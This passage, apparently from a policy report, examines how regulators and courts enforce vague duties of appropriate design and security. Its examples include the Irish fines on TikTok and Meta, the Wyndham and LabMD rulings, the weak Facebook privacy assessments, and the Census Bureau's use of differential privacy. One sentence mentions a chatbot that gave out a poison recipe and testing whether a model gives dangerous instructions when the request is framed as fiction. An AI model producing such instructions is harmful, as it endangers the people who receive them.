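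The TikTok decision of September 2023 raised the same question more sharply. It covered the second half of 2020, when every new account was public by default. A pop-up offered children a choice between "Go Private" and "Skip", according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *DPC fines TikTok €345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data*. The DPC still treated the public account as the default, even though pressing "Skip" was technically a choice. This was sensible, since a child who ignored the question ended up with a public account. The DPC also thought the wording seemed "to trivialise the decision to opt for a private account", as quoted in The Irish Times' *TikTok motivates millions of children to skip privacy setting, Irish regulator finds* (2023).

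Another TikTok feature, Family Pairing, let a parent link an account to a child's. TikTok did not check that the adult was a relative, and the linked adult could switch on direct messages for some teenagers who otherwise could not receive them. An inspector could also verify this with two test accounts belonging to strangers.

In the same case, Italy's authority wanted a finding that TikTok's age checks breached Article 25(1) because children under 13 could get past them. The Board expressed "serious doubts" about how well the checks worked but declined to order that finding, and the DPC found no such infringement, as Irish Legal News' *TikTok fined €345m over GDPR breaches* reported. The same regulators, examining the same company over the same period, could establish a breach when they only had to see what the default setting was, but not when they had to judge whether a protection was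 good enough for its time.

More than half of TikTok's €345 million fine was for unclear information, not design. IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data* puts that part at €180 million. TikTok had told children that "everyone" or "anyone" could see their accounts, without making clear whether this included people who had never registered. The remaining €165 million covered the public defaults and Family Pairing.

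In July 2026 the EU also made a finding on children's TikTok accounts under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms open to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security, a duty as open-ended as Article 25(1). In July 2025 the European Commission made this duty more concrete with guidelines that recommend making minors' accounts private by default. The Commission itself enforces the act against the largest platforms, which can appeal to the EU's General Court, so these cases do not pass through the DPC or the Irish courts.

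### The stolen login tokens

In December 2024 the DPC fined Meta €251 million over a September 2018 attack on Facebook. Of this, €240 million was reportedly for violating Article 25, and the rest was for failures in how Meta reported and recorded the breach. The attackers stole user tokens, which keep people logged in. The attack affected about 29 million accounts worldwide, including about 3 million in the European Economic Area (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The exposed data included religion, private contact details and posts, and some of it was about children.

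The weakness came from three features that each worked more or less as intended. "View As" let a user see how her profile looked to someone else, such as a colleague. A tool for posting birthday wishes appeared on that page by mistake, and it included a video uploader. The uploader created a login token for the colleague instead of the user. Anyone who held the token could enter the colleague's account, and from there use the same method to enter the accounts of the colleague's friends. The attackers wrote programs to automate this.

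A precise rule that no page may issue a token for anyone except the logged-in user could have excluded this flaw. Engineers could write that rule as a specification, test the code against it, and, if the code is small enough, even prove that it complies. An inspector could not have found the flaw by opening an account and reading the settings, and an engineer who checked each feature separately would probably have missed it too. The DPC learned of the flaw because attackers exploited it and Meta reported the breach.

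The DPC's Article 25 fines for this attack and for the scraping are similar, although the scrapers' file covered about eighteen times as many people. The attack's greater harm to each person may explain this, since a stolen token gave access to the whole account, while the scrapers got mainly a phone number and public details. Without a published method for weighing the number of people against the harm to each, a company could hardly have predicted either fine.

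### The designs changed before the fines

In all four cases the company had changed the design before the DPC reached its decision.

IT Pro's *"Unacceptable" data scraping lands Meta a £228m data protection fine* reports Meta's statement that it had removed the ability to scrape its features using phone numbers during the period under investigation. The removal came at least a year and a half before the inquiry opened. Facebook closed the token flaw in September 2018, within days of discovering the attack. TikTok made the accounts of users under 16 private by default in January 2021, eight months before the DPC started its inquiry.

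Instagram is the best candidate for a change made under regulatory pressure. The DPC began that inquiry in September 2020, and Meta changed the settings while the inquiry was under way, by its own account more than a year before the fine. New users under 18 now get a private account automatically, according to Meta's comments in Reed Smith's *Irish DPC fines Instagram a record €405 million*. But Meta had other reasons to act then. The UK's children's code, which requires high privacy settings by default for under-18s, came fully into force in September 2021, and several platforms changed their settings for young users in the months before.

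So the fines did not cause these changes, though the prospect of a fine may have contributed. The DPC also attached orders to its decisions and gave TikTok three months to comply fully. Such an order can help if the company has fixed only part of the problem or might later reverse the change. It can do little for the people in the scraped file, whose phone numbers are still circulating.

### Appeals and unpaid fines

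The companies have contested these decisions, and no court is yet reported to have ruled on whether any of the four designs breached Article 25. Meta's challenge in the scraping case has moved slowly. It brought two proceedings in the Irish High Court, a statutory appeal against the fines and a judicial review, in which a court examines whether an authority acted lawfully. In the judicial review, Meta argues that Ireland's constitution does not allow a body that is not a court to impose such large penalties. If that argument succeeded, the DPC's other large fines would be at risk too.

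In 2024 the High Court put both proceedings on hold, at Meta's request, until the EU's Court of Justice had decided a related case brought by WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The DPC appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal lifted the hold, according to The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules* (2025). The court called further delay "clearly inimical" to an efficient decision. It also stressed that a regulator's decision is valid until a court rules otherwise, according to Solicitors Journal's *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd vs The Data Protection Commissioner*. The court expected the EU ruling by the end of that month, but it came eleven months later, so the hold would have delayed the case by almost another year. The Court of Appeal's judgment is the last reported step in the case, and it dealt only with timing.

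In February 2026 the Court of Justice held that companies can also challenge the Board's instructions to the DPC directly in the EU courts, as the Law Society of Ireland's *WhatsApp can challenge EDPB decision* (2026) reported. The case concerned a €225 million fine on WhatsApp that the DPC had increased on the Board's instructions. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects the ruling to revive several actions that Meta has brought against the Board. The ruling does not help Meta in the scraping case, where the authorities agreed and the Board had no dispute to settle. It could matter for TikTok, because the Board ordered the DPC to add a finding that TikTok had nudged children towards less private options.

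Meta also announced appeals against the Instagram and token fines, and TikTok went to court over the children's decision. In 2026 the High Court largely upheld a separate decision against TikTok, which Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* says involved a €530 million fine for transferring personal data outside the EU.

Even a completed appeal may not settle whether a design was good enough. When LinkedIn appealed against €310 million in fines, the High Court held that the statutory appeal covers only the decision to impose a fine, not the finding of an infringement, as reported in Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*. A company that wants to overturn the finding would need another route, such as judicial review, where judges are usually reluctant to replace an authority's technical assessment with their own. It is unclear how strictly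 courts will apply this limit, because in the TikTok data transfer case the High Court examined the infringement findings and upheld them.

A DPC fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal delays that confirmation, so the companies keep their money in the meantime. Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) reported that the DPC had collected €17.5 million by February. By September 2026 it had collected barely €20 million of the about €4.5 billion it had levied, or less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Each of the four fines is more than ten times the whole sum collected, so Meta and TikTok cannot have paid any of them in full by then.

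The figure is low even though the DPC has mostly won its recent cases in the Irish courts. In May 2026 the High Court rejected every ground of Meta's challenge to a draft decision that could lead to a fine of up to €430 million, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). But a company that appeals gains several years even if it eventually loses, and in that time it can sell the next version of its product. In November, The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reported that Google had begun challenging a €403 million fine for its use of location data.

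## How courts have treated duties of reasonable and appropriate security

No court has yet decided whether Meta's or TikTok's designs met Article 25, but judges in the EU and the United States have ruled on the closely related duty to keep personal data reasonably secure. Article 32 of the GDPR requires "appropriate" security measures and lists much the same factors as Article 25(1). US federal law has no general equivalent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, derives a duty of reasonable security from an old ban on unfair business practices.

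### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that someone had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and published personal data. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman, identified in court papers as VB, sought 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. The agency produced documents meant to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

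She could hardly have proved it, since she had no access to the agency's systems. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the GDPR to such a case. The Court of Justice answered in December 2023, in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, and gave each side part of what it wanted.

In the agency's favor, the Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", which implies that some risk will remain. It also allows controllers to show that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach counted as a violation. The security duty is therefore an obligation of means. In January 2024 the Court applied the same rule to a case in which staff at the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn had mistakenly given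 one customer's papers to another.

In VB's case, the Court held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate, even when it is the defendant in a claim for damages. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove the measures were inappropriate. The Sofia court had therefore been wrong to put the burden of proof on VB. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had described this as liability for presumed fault, according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023). The agency is presumed to be at fault but can avoid liability by proving otherwise, which it could not do under strict liability.

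The Court also held that national judges must first identify the risks of the processing, including their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the controller's measures suited those risks. Judges must look beyond what the controller intended and examine the measures themselves, how the controller applied them and their practical effect on security. A controller that shows only its written policies should fail this test.

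Judges may need expert help with such an examination, but the Court would not let experts decide the case. National law cannot require an expert report every time, because other evidence, such as a recent review by an independent authority, may be enough. A judge also cannot treat a favourable report as automatic proof that the security was adequate.

This is difficult for an ordinary court. But a judge in a damages claim does not have to resolve every technical doubt, because if the evidence leaves the matter open, the judge decides that point against the controller.

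A claimant still has to show that she suffered damage and that the infringement caused it. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, fear of misuse can count as damage, and a controller may have to pay compensation for an attack by criminals unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The court only interprets the law, so it left VB's claim for the Bulgarian judges to decide. If all six million people had claimed as much as VB and won, the agency would have owed about €3 billion.

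### Wyndham and fair notice

The American ban covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress left "unfair" open because it thought businesses would invent new unfair practices faster than lawmakers could list them. Since 1994 the statute has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits of the practice do not outweigh.

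The FTC began using this power against companies with poor data security in 2005, and nearly all of them settled, but the hotel company Wyndham did not. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud, according to the FTC. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) lists the security failures the FTC alleged. Hotels stored card details in readable text. One hotel's system, made by Micros, used "micros" as both the user name and password. Another hotel connected to the network with an operating system that had not had a security update in more than three years. In the second attack, the hackers reused malicious software from the first, and Wyndham did not notice for two months.

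Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. The US Constitution entitles people to fair notice of what the law forbids, and Wyndham said this entitled it to know the FTC's requirements with "ascertainable certainty". The appeals court disagreed. That standard applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, but Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that no such interpretation existed. It was therefore entitled only to fair notice of what the statute itself meant.

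The judges read the statute as a cost-benefit test. A company has to compare the probability and size of the harm at its present level of security with the cost of improving it. Suppose that $2 million of improvements would have prevented all three attacks on Wyndham, which led to $10.6 million in fraud. The improvements would have been worth making if the chance of such attacks was above about one in five. A company and a regulator could disagree about that chance in good faith before the first attack, but doing so would be much harder after the second. The court accepted that some cases would be close, but held that fair notice does not require a rule precise enough to eliminate them. It requires only that a company be able to foresee that a court might find against it.

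Wyndham's was not a close case. The FTC accused it of having no firewall at critical points and no encryption for certain files, rather than of having weak ones. An FTC guidebook from 2007 had advised against many of the same practices, and in 2006 the FTC had published a complaint with closely matching allegations against a payment company, CardSystems Solutions. The judges conceded that the FTC's earlier settlements were of little use in working out exactly what the law required.

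The appeal came early in the case, so the court took the FTC's allegations as true and did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. Wyndham settled later that year, before any court had decided that question.

### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer, had more security than Wyndham allegedly did. It trained its staff, monitored its network and used firewalls, antivirus software and password controls. But around 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on her work computer. She had set it to share her documents folder, which for almost a year held a 1,718-page file containing the social security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 patients.

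Tiversa, a data security company, found and downloaded the file in February 2008. Tiversa then tried to sell its services to LabMD, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC brought a case against LabMD in 2013, and its administrative judge dismissed it for lack of proof that consumers had suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least twenty years.

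The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck the order down in June 2018. Writing for the court in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory's security had been unfair. He objected to the order because it required LabMD to overhaul its security without specifying how.

Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC tells a court that LabMD has left out some measure, x, and so has no reasonably designed programme. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does. The order does not mention x, so its text gives the judge no basis for choosing between them, and the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could then demand y, then z, until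 the court was in effect running the laboratory.

The order's imprecision was more serious because violating an FTC order carried a penalty of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation, which could total about $15 million a year. Tjoflat held that penalising a company under such an imprecise order could violate its right to due process.

He also suggested that an order telling LabMD to eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorised programs would have been acceptable. An inspector could check compliance by trying to install LimeWire on a work computer.

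The story of the two experts is not entirely convincing, because courts often choose between experts, including in ordinary negligence cases about whether someone took reasonable care. Its force depends partly on the standard of proof. Tjoflat imagined a contempt hearing, where the FTC needs "clear and convincing" evidence. But the FTC had issued the LabMD order itself. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, points out that the government enforces such orders through suits for civil penalties, where it has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. On that lower standard, a judge could rule for the more persuasive expert, though LabMD would still have had to guess beforehand which expert that would be.

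### Why the results differ

The European and American rulings differ partly because they put the burden of proof on different parties. The Bulgarian agency has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, so it would lose the point if two equally credible experts disagreed about them. In the LabMD hearing, the FTC would lose on the same evidence because it had the burden of proof.

The courts were also reviewing different things. VB wanted compensation for something that had already happened, so the judges only had to decide whether the agency's measures had been good enough, not what it should do next. The LabMD order governed the company's future conduct, and LabMD could face a penalty on any day under it without being able to tell how to avoid one.

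The same distinction reconciles LabMD with Wyndham. Wyndham challenged the statute, which has to be general because it applies to every business in the country. LabMD challenged an order that the FTC had written for a single company after years of investigation, when it knew what had gone wrong and could have said so. It is reasonable to expect such an order to be more precise than the statute. On this reading, a regulator can find a breach of a vague duty, but must then tell the company specifically what to change.

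Under a rule like the European one, the company whose chatbot gave out the poison recipe would have to prove that its thousands of tests were adequate for the risk. Under the LabMD approach, a regulator could order the company to test, before each release, whether the model gives dangerous instructions when the request is presented as fiction, but could not just order it to make the model reasonably safe.

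### How the FTC rewrote its orders

According to *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, most of the FTC's existing data security orders had wording similar to LabMD's, so the ruling put many of them in doubt. The FTC held a hearing on data security in December 2018 and began to write its orders differently. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020), by the then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, describes the changes, which appeared in seven orders from 2019, including those against the credit bureau Equifax and the router maker D-Link.

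The new orders name specific safeguards, such as encryption, access controls, yearly staff training or a system for installing security updates, to address the problems in the complaint. They also make senior managers answerable. The company must present its written security programme to its board every year, and a senior officer must certify to the FTC that the company is complying.

Smith cites research in which companies with a security chief in top management were about 35 per cent less likely to have a breach. This is weak support for the certificates. The study counted reported breaches, and companies that promote their security chief may differ from others in many ways. It also did not test whether a signature makes a difference.

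The largest change concerned the outside assessors who review a company's programme every two years. Under the old orders, an assessor described the safeguards, explained why they were appropriate and certified that the programme worked. According to Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*, the new orders also require the assessor to look for gaps and weaknesses, and forbid the company to mislead the assessor. Assessors must base their conclusions on evidence such as their own samples and interviews with employees. They must keep their working papers and give them to the FTC on request. The FTC can also refuse to reapprove an assessor, which forces the company to hire another.

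Sperry (2020) wrote in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* that the changes dealt with only a small part of earlier objections to how the FTC develops its data security law. Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020) judged the new orders no better than the old ones in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*, though Meal had been one of Wyndham's lawyers.

The critics are partly right, because the new orders add named safeguards but keep the general demand for a comprehensive security programme. If a company fails to encrypt its files, the FTC can now cite the order's encryption requirement, but if the company neglects something the order does not name, the case again depends on the two experts. The named safeguards also come from the complaint, so they mostly prevent a repeat of the last failure.

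Later orders have placed more responsibility on individuals. In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order that bound both Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and its chief executive. If he later runs another company that collects data on enough people, he must set up a security programme there too.

### What Facebook's assessors examined

Facebook had been under one of the older orders since 2012, when it settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy. The order barred it from misrepresenting how much access outsiders had to users' data. It also required a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, with an outside assessment every two years. FTC officials had high hopes for the assessments, which they often called audits. David Vladeck, who then ran the consumer protection bureau, said they would make sure that companies "bake privacy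 in at every step".

In 2014 an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data on millions of Facebook users, and its developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The estimated number of people affected later rose to 87 million.

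The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years from 12 February 2015 and concluded that its controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy obtained by EPIC (2018), an American privacy group. The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reported that the assessment covered the period in which Cambridge Analytica gained access to Facebook users' data. Engadget reported that the app collected the data before the assessment period began, but EPIC's *FOIA Cases* states that collection continued until 2016. On either account, Facebook learned during the two years assessed that a developer had sold its users' data, and the assessment was still favourable.

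Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, studied the public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments and found that they did not test very much. Both companies had chosen an attestation, a type of review in which management writes statements about its own programme and the assessor looks for evidence that they are true. Letters about Facebook's 2013 assessment, which EPIC (2018) also obtained, list nine such statements supported by 61 controls. Google had seven, including that it had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

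One security expert whom Gray quotes compares a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete builds the bar and sets its height. Another uses passwords to explain how an assessment differs from an audit. An assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set a weak one and sees whether the system accepts it. PwC seemed to accept this distinction in comments to The New York Times, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*.

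Gray also lists what the assessors seem to have left out. They did not trace where personal data went inside the company and after it left, which is usually the core of a privacy audit. For Facebook, this would have had to include data that went to outside apps. Nor did they examine whether users understood what they had agreed to. The public version of Google's first assessment does not mention that the FTC had pursued the company for tracking Safari users, although the assessment covered the same period. Some of the missing material may be in the redacted passages, and Gray called her paper a work in progress.

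A weak assessment can be worse than none if the company can use it as a defence. In 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the FTC's action against the identity protection company LifeLock, arguing that the FTC should not fault security that an outside assessor had approved. The FTC can also penalise a company for a weak assessment, as it did in 2017 when it accused Upromise, a savings rewards service, of submitting assessments that were too narrow.

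Press coverage of Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, not an assessment, led the FTC to investigate Facebook again. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about who could get their data and had done too little to check on app developers. The first allegation is easier to prove, because a court can compare what Facebook told its users with what it did. Because the case settled, no judge had to decide whether the clause about a reasonably designed programme was precise enough to enforce.

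The new order created a privacy committee on Facebook's board, required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, and gave the assessor more to examine. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and proposed to tighten the order again. PwC had earlier given a favourable opinion, so the new findings suggest that the stricter instructions had some effect. But the company disputed that the problems amounted to a violation. In its reply to the FTC's preliminary findings, Meta (2024) said it had "more than satisfied" every requirement in the part of the order that governs its privacy programme.

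## Differential privacy in the 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 census tables with differential privacy, which gave it a precise definition of adequate privacy to test against. Facebook's assessors, the European regulators and the judges in the LabMD case had no such definition. The Bureau also has a confidentiality duty that is stricter on paper than Article 25 of the GDPR.

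### The duty and the 2010 tables

The duty is in section 9 of Title 13, the part of federal law that governs the census. Bureau staff commit a crime if they publish anything in which the answers of "any particular" person or business "can be identified". Unlike Article 25, section 9 does not mention cost, risk or the state of the art, so read literally, it requires the Bureau to prevent all such identification. But Title 13 also requires the Bureau to give the states detailed population counts for redrawing voting districts. These counts go down to the census block, the smallest unit on the Bureau's maps, which may have only one resident. Nearly every count reveals something about the people counted, so the Bureau could publish almost nothing if it allowed no risk.

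In 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. Before making its tables, it exchanged the locations of some households, mostly unusual ones, with those of households elsewhere. It still treated the swapped file of 308,745,538 people as confidential. It released individual records only for a 10 per cent sample, and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables for single blocks from the same file without further protection, because it assumed that totals reveal less than records do.

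Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist during the 2020 census. The paper's simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives the resident's race, another his sex and age group, and a third whether he is Hispanic. Together they describe a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29.

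Larger blocks need a computer, which treats each published total as an equation and searches for a set of records that satisfies them all. For one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits. It contains only one man in his late sixties, and he is white, while most of his neighbours are Black. Anyone who knew that man's address and age could work out his race from the tables.

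The team did this for the whole country with 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, exactly one set of records, with ages grouped into 38 bands, fitted the tables. An attacker could confirm this from the published tables alone.

The reconstructed records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to two lists of named people. One came from commercial data that the Bureau had bought around 2010. The other was an extract from the census itself, used to simulate an attacker with excellent data. The team then compared the race and ethnicity in each matched record with the person's confidential census answers. Using the census extract, the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 208.5 million people, or 78 per cent of those it matched. Using the commercial list, it did so for 68.5 million, or 41 per cent.

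### Whether the attack beat guessing

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, compared the Bureau's early reports of this experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they simulated how many matches chance alone would produce and concluded that chance explained most of the matches the Bureau had reported. For example, if nine of a block's ten residents are white, anyone who guesses "white" for all ten will be right nine times without learning anybody's census answers.

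Abowd and colleagues concede this for the population as a whole. Guessing that people had the most common race and ethnicity in their block was right for 77 per cent of those on the better list, almost as often as the attack was. On the commercial list, guessing did better than the attack.

They reply that the overall rate is the wrong measure, because confidentiality is breached only when an attacker learns something about a person that the tables would not have revealed without that person's own answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of people identify as white. A stranger can therefore guess that a given resident is white even if that resident never returned the form, but cannot guess from the neighbours that the tenth resident of the block is Asian.

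The team therefore looked at 3.4 million people who lived in exactly reconstructed blocks, were the only resident of their sex and age band, and did not have the block's most common race or ethnicity. The attack matched 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred the race or ethnicity of 2.3 million of those, or 95 per cent. Guessing the most common answer was right for 2.5 per cent, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right for 20 per cent.

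Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that the Bureau had picked one. In response, Abowd's team measured how far the alternatives could differ and found that, nationwide, no other reconstruction could change more than 20.1 per cent of the records, ignoring differences in exact age within an age band. Both claims can be true, since slight variation within each of many blocks produces an enormous number of combinations. But Muralidhar's objection does not apply to the 97 million people whose blocks have only one solution.

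*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues that vulnerable people were still protected because the Bureau made the tables from swapped data. The 95 per cent figure is strong evidence against this argument, since the team checked its results against the original, unswapped answers.

The experiment has limits. The attacker needs a good list of names, addresses and birth dates, and learns only race and ethnicity, which many people do not hide. Nobody has shown that an outsider did this with the 2010 tables. Several members of the team had also helped to build the system that replaced swapping. Under section 9, though, the question is whether someone "can" identify the data, even if nobody has. The 2.3 million people are less than 1 per cent of the population, but the statute protects "any particular" individual.

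### The definition and two small examples

According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census against known attacks. It turned to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists had introduced in 2006.

Let M be a computation that makes some random choices, such as a program that adds random errors to a table. Let D be the data, and let D′ be the same data with one person's record changed. M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

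Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Pr is the probability over M's random choices, and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, each output has the same probability whatever the person answered, so no one can learn anything from the output about her answer or anyone else's. If ε is 0.1, changing her answer can make any output at most about 11 per cent more likely. M can also be a program that trains a language model.

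The inequality limits how much the output can change an attacker's beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her neighbour gave a certain answer, which is odds of 1 to 9. If e^ε is 3, the output can raise those odds to at most 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. This holds even if she knows everybody else's answers.

Randomised response is a simple case. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever taken drugs. Each person tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. In general,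 if people answer at random with probability p, the ratio is (2 − p)/p.

The survey still works. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", the best estimate is that 300 have taken drugs, because 150 of them would say "yes" truthfully and about 250 people would say it at random. The margin of error is about twice that of an ordinary survey.

An agency that already holds the true answers can instead add noise to the total, which requires much less noise. Suppose 12 people in a block are over 80. Changing one person's record changes that count by at most 1. The agency adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, in which the likelihood of an error x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The inequality holds if b is 1/ε.

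With ε at 0.5, b is 2. Suppose the agency publishes 13.4. The error is 1.4 if the true count is 12 and 0.4 if it is 13. The smaller error is more likely by a factor of e^((1.4 − 0.4)/2), or e^0.5, which is exactly the limit. The published count is within 6 of the true count 95 per cent of the time. An error of 6 would spoil the count for a small block but hardly matter for a city.

Suppose the agency publishes the same count again with fresh noise. The probabilities of the two outputs multiply, so the ratio can reach e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1, which means the epsilons add. After ten releases, the total epsilon is 5 and the ratio can reach e^5, or about 148. An attacker who averages the ten figures removes more than two-thirds of the typical error. An agency therefore sets a total epsilon and divides it among its tables. *Census TopDown* (2022) compares this total to a fiscal budget.

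| Epsilon | Largest change in an attacker's odds | Share of random answers in the survey | Error on one count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 76% | within 6 |
| 1.1 | 3 times | 50% | within 2.7 |
| 5 | 148 times | 1.3% | within 0.6 |
| 17.14 | 28 million times | 1 in 14 million | within 0.17 |

### An epsilon of 17.14

The last row is the budget for the 2020 census. In June 2021 the Bureau announced an epsilon of 17.14 for the redistricting tables about people, plus 2.47 for those about housing. At an epsilon of 17.14, the inequality alone gives very little protection. An attacker who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion about someone's answer could end up 96 per cent sure of it without any breach of the guarantee. If the Bureau had used randomised response at this epsilon, it would have randomised about 24 answers out of 331 million.

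But the loss is usually much smaller than a factor of 28 million. The Bureau drew its noise from a bell curve instead of the Laplace distribution and used zero-concentrated differential privacy, a version of the definition in which a parameter ρ (rho) limits how likely each level of loss is. The Bureau set ρ at 2.56 for the person tables. For an attacker who knows everyone else's answers and uses every noisy figure, the median factor is at most about e^2.56, or 13, and the chance that the factor exceeds 28 million is less than one in ten billion. The budget also covers counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas down to the block, and an attacker interested in a single answer may be able to use only part of it.

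Abowd and colleagues also tested their attack against the new system. They applied that system to the 2010 data, using the settings for the more detailed tables that followed the redistricting release. For the vulnerable group, the attack's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to about 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that proportional guessing achieves. With the older method, the attack was still right 78 per cent of the time even when the team swapped half of all homes.

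So the Bureau had a proof but, like a company without one, still needed a test to show that the protection worked. The proof covers every possible attack, but the limit it sets is weak. The test result is much more reassuring, though it covers only one kind of attack and a cleverer attack might do better.

### What officials still had to choose

No theorem determines what epsilon should be. Bureau slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describe the total budget as "set as policy, not hard-wired", and name the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee as the body that sets it. In April 2021 the Bureau released trial data with an epsilon of 10.3 for the person tables. People who draw districts and others who rely on census data wanted more accuracy, and the committee raised it to 17.14. This increased the worst-case factor from about 30,000 to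 about 28 million.

Title 13 sets no accuracy target, so officials also had to decide how much error was acceptable. For the April trial, they aimed to get the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population right to within five percentage points at least 95 per cent of the time in areas with 500 or more people.

The Census Bureau also had to choose the unit of protection, and its guarantee for the person tables covers a change to one person's record. If a household of five shares a secret, such as having more residents than the lease allows, the limit for all five records is five times epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.5, the factor is 12 for the household, compared with 1.65 for one person.

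The Bureau added no noise to some figures, including each state's total population, which determines its number of seats in the House of Representatives, and the number of homes in each block. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, call these figures invariants and say that the Bureau leaves them out of the privacy accounting "as matter of policy".

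The published epsilon, unit and invariants give a court a far more exact description of the protection than Meta ever gave the Irish regulator. The mathematics does not determine whether an epsilon of 17.14 leaves data that someone "can" identify, so the court would still have to decide that.

### Redistricting and the lawsuits

Both the noise and the adjustment that followed it made block counts less reliable. The TopDown Algorithm, the program that protected the redistricting data, adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. This did not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it introduced bias. Raising negative counts to zero added people to very small groups, so the program had to remove people from larger groups to keep the totals consistent.

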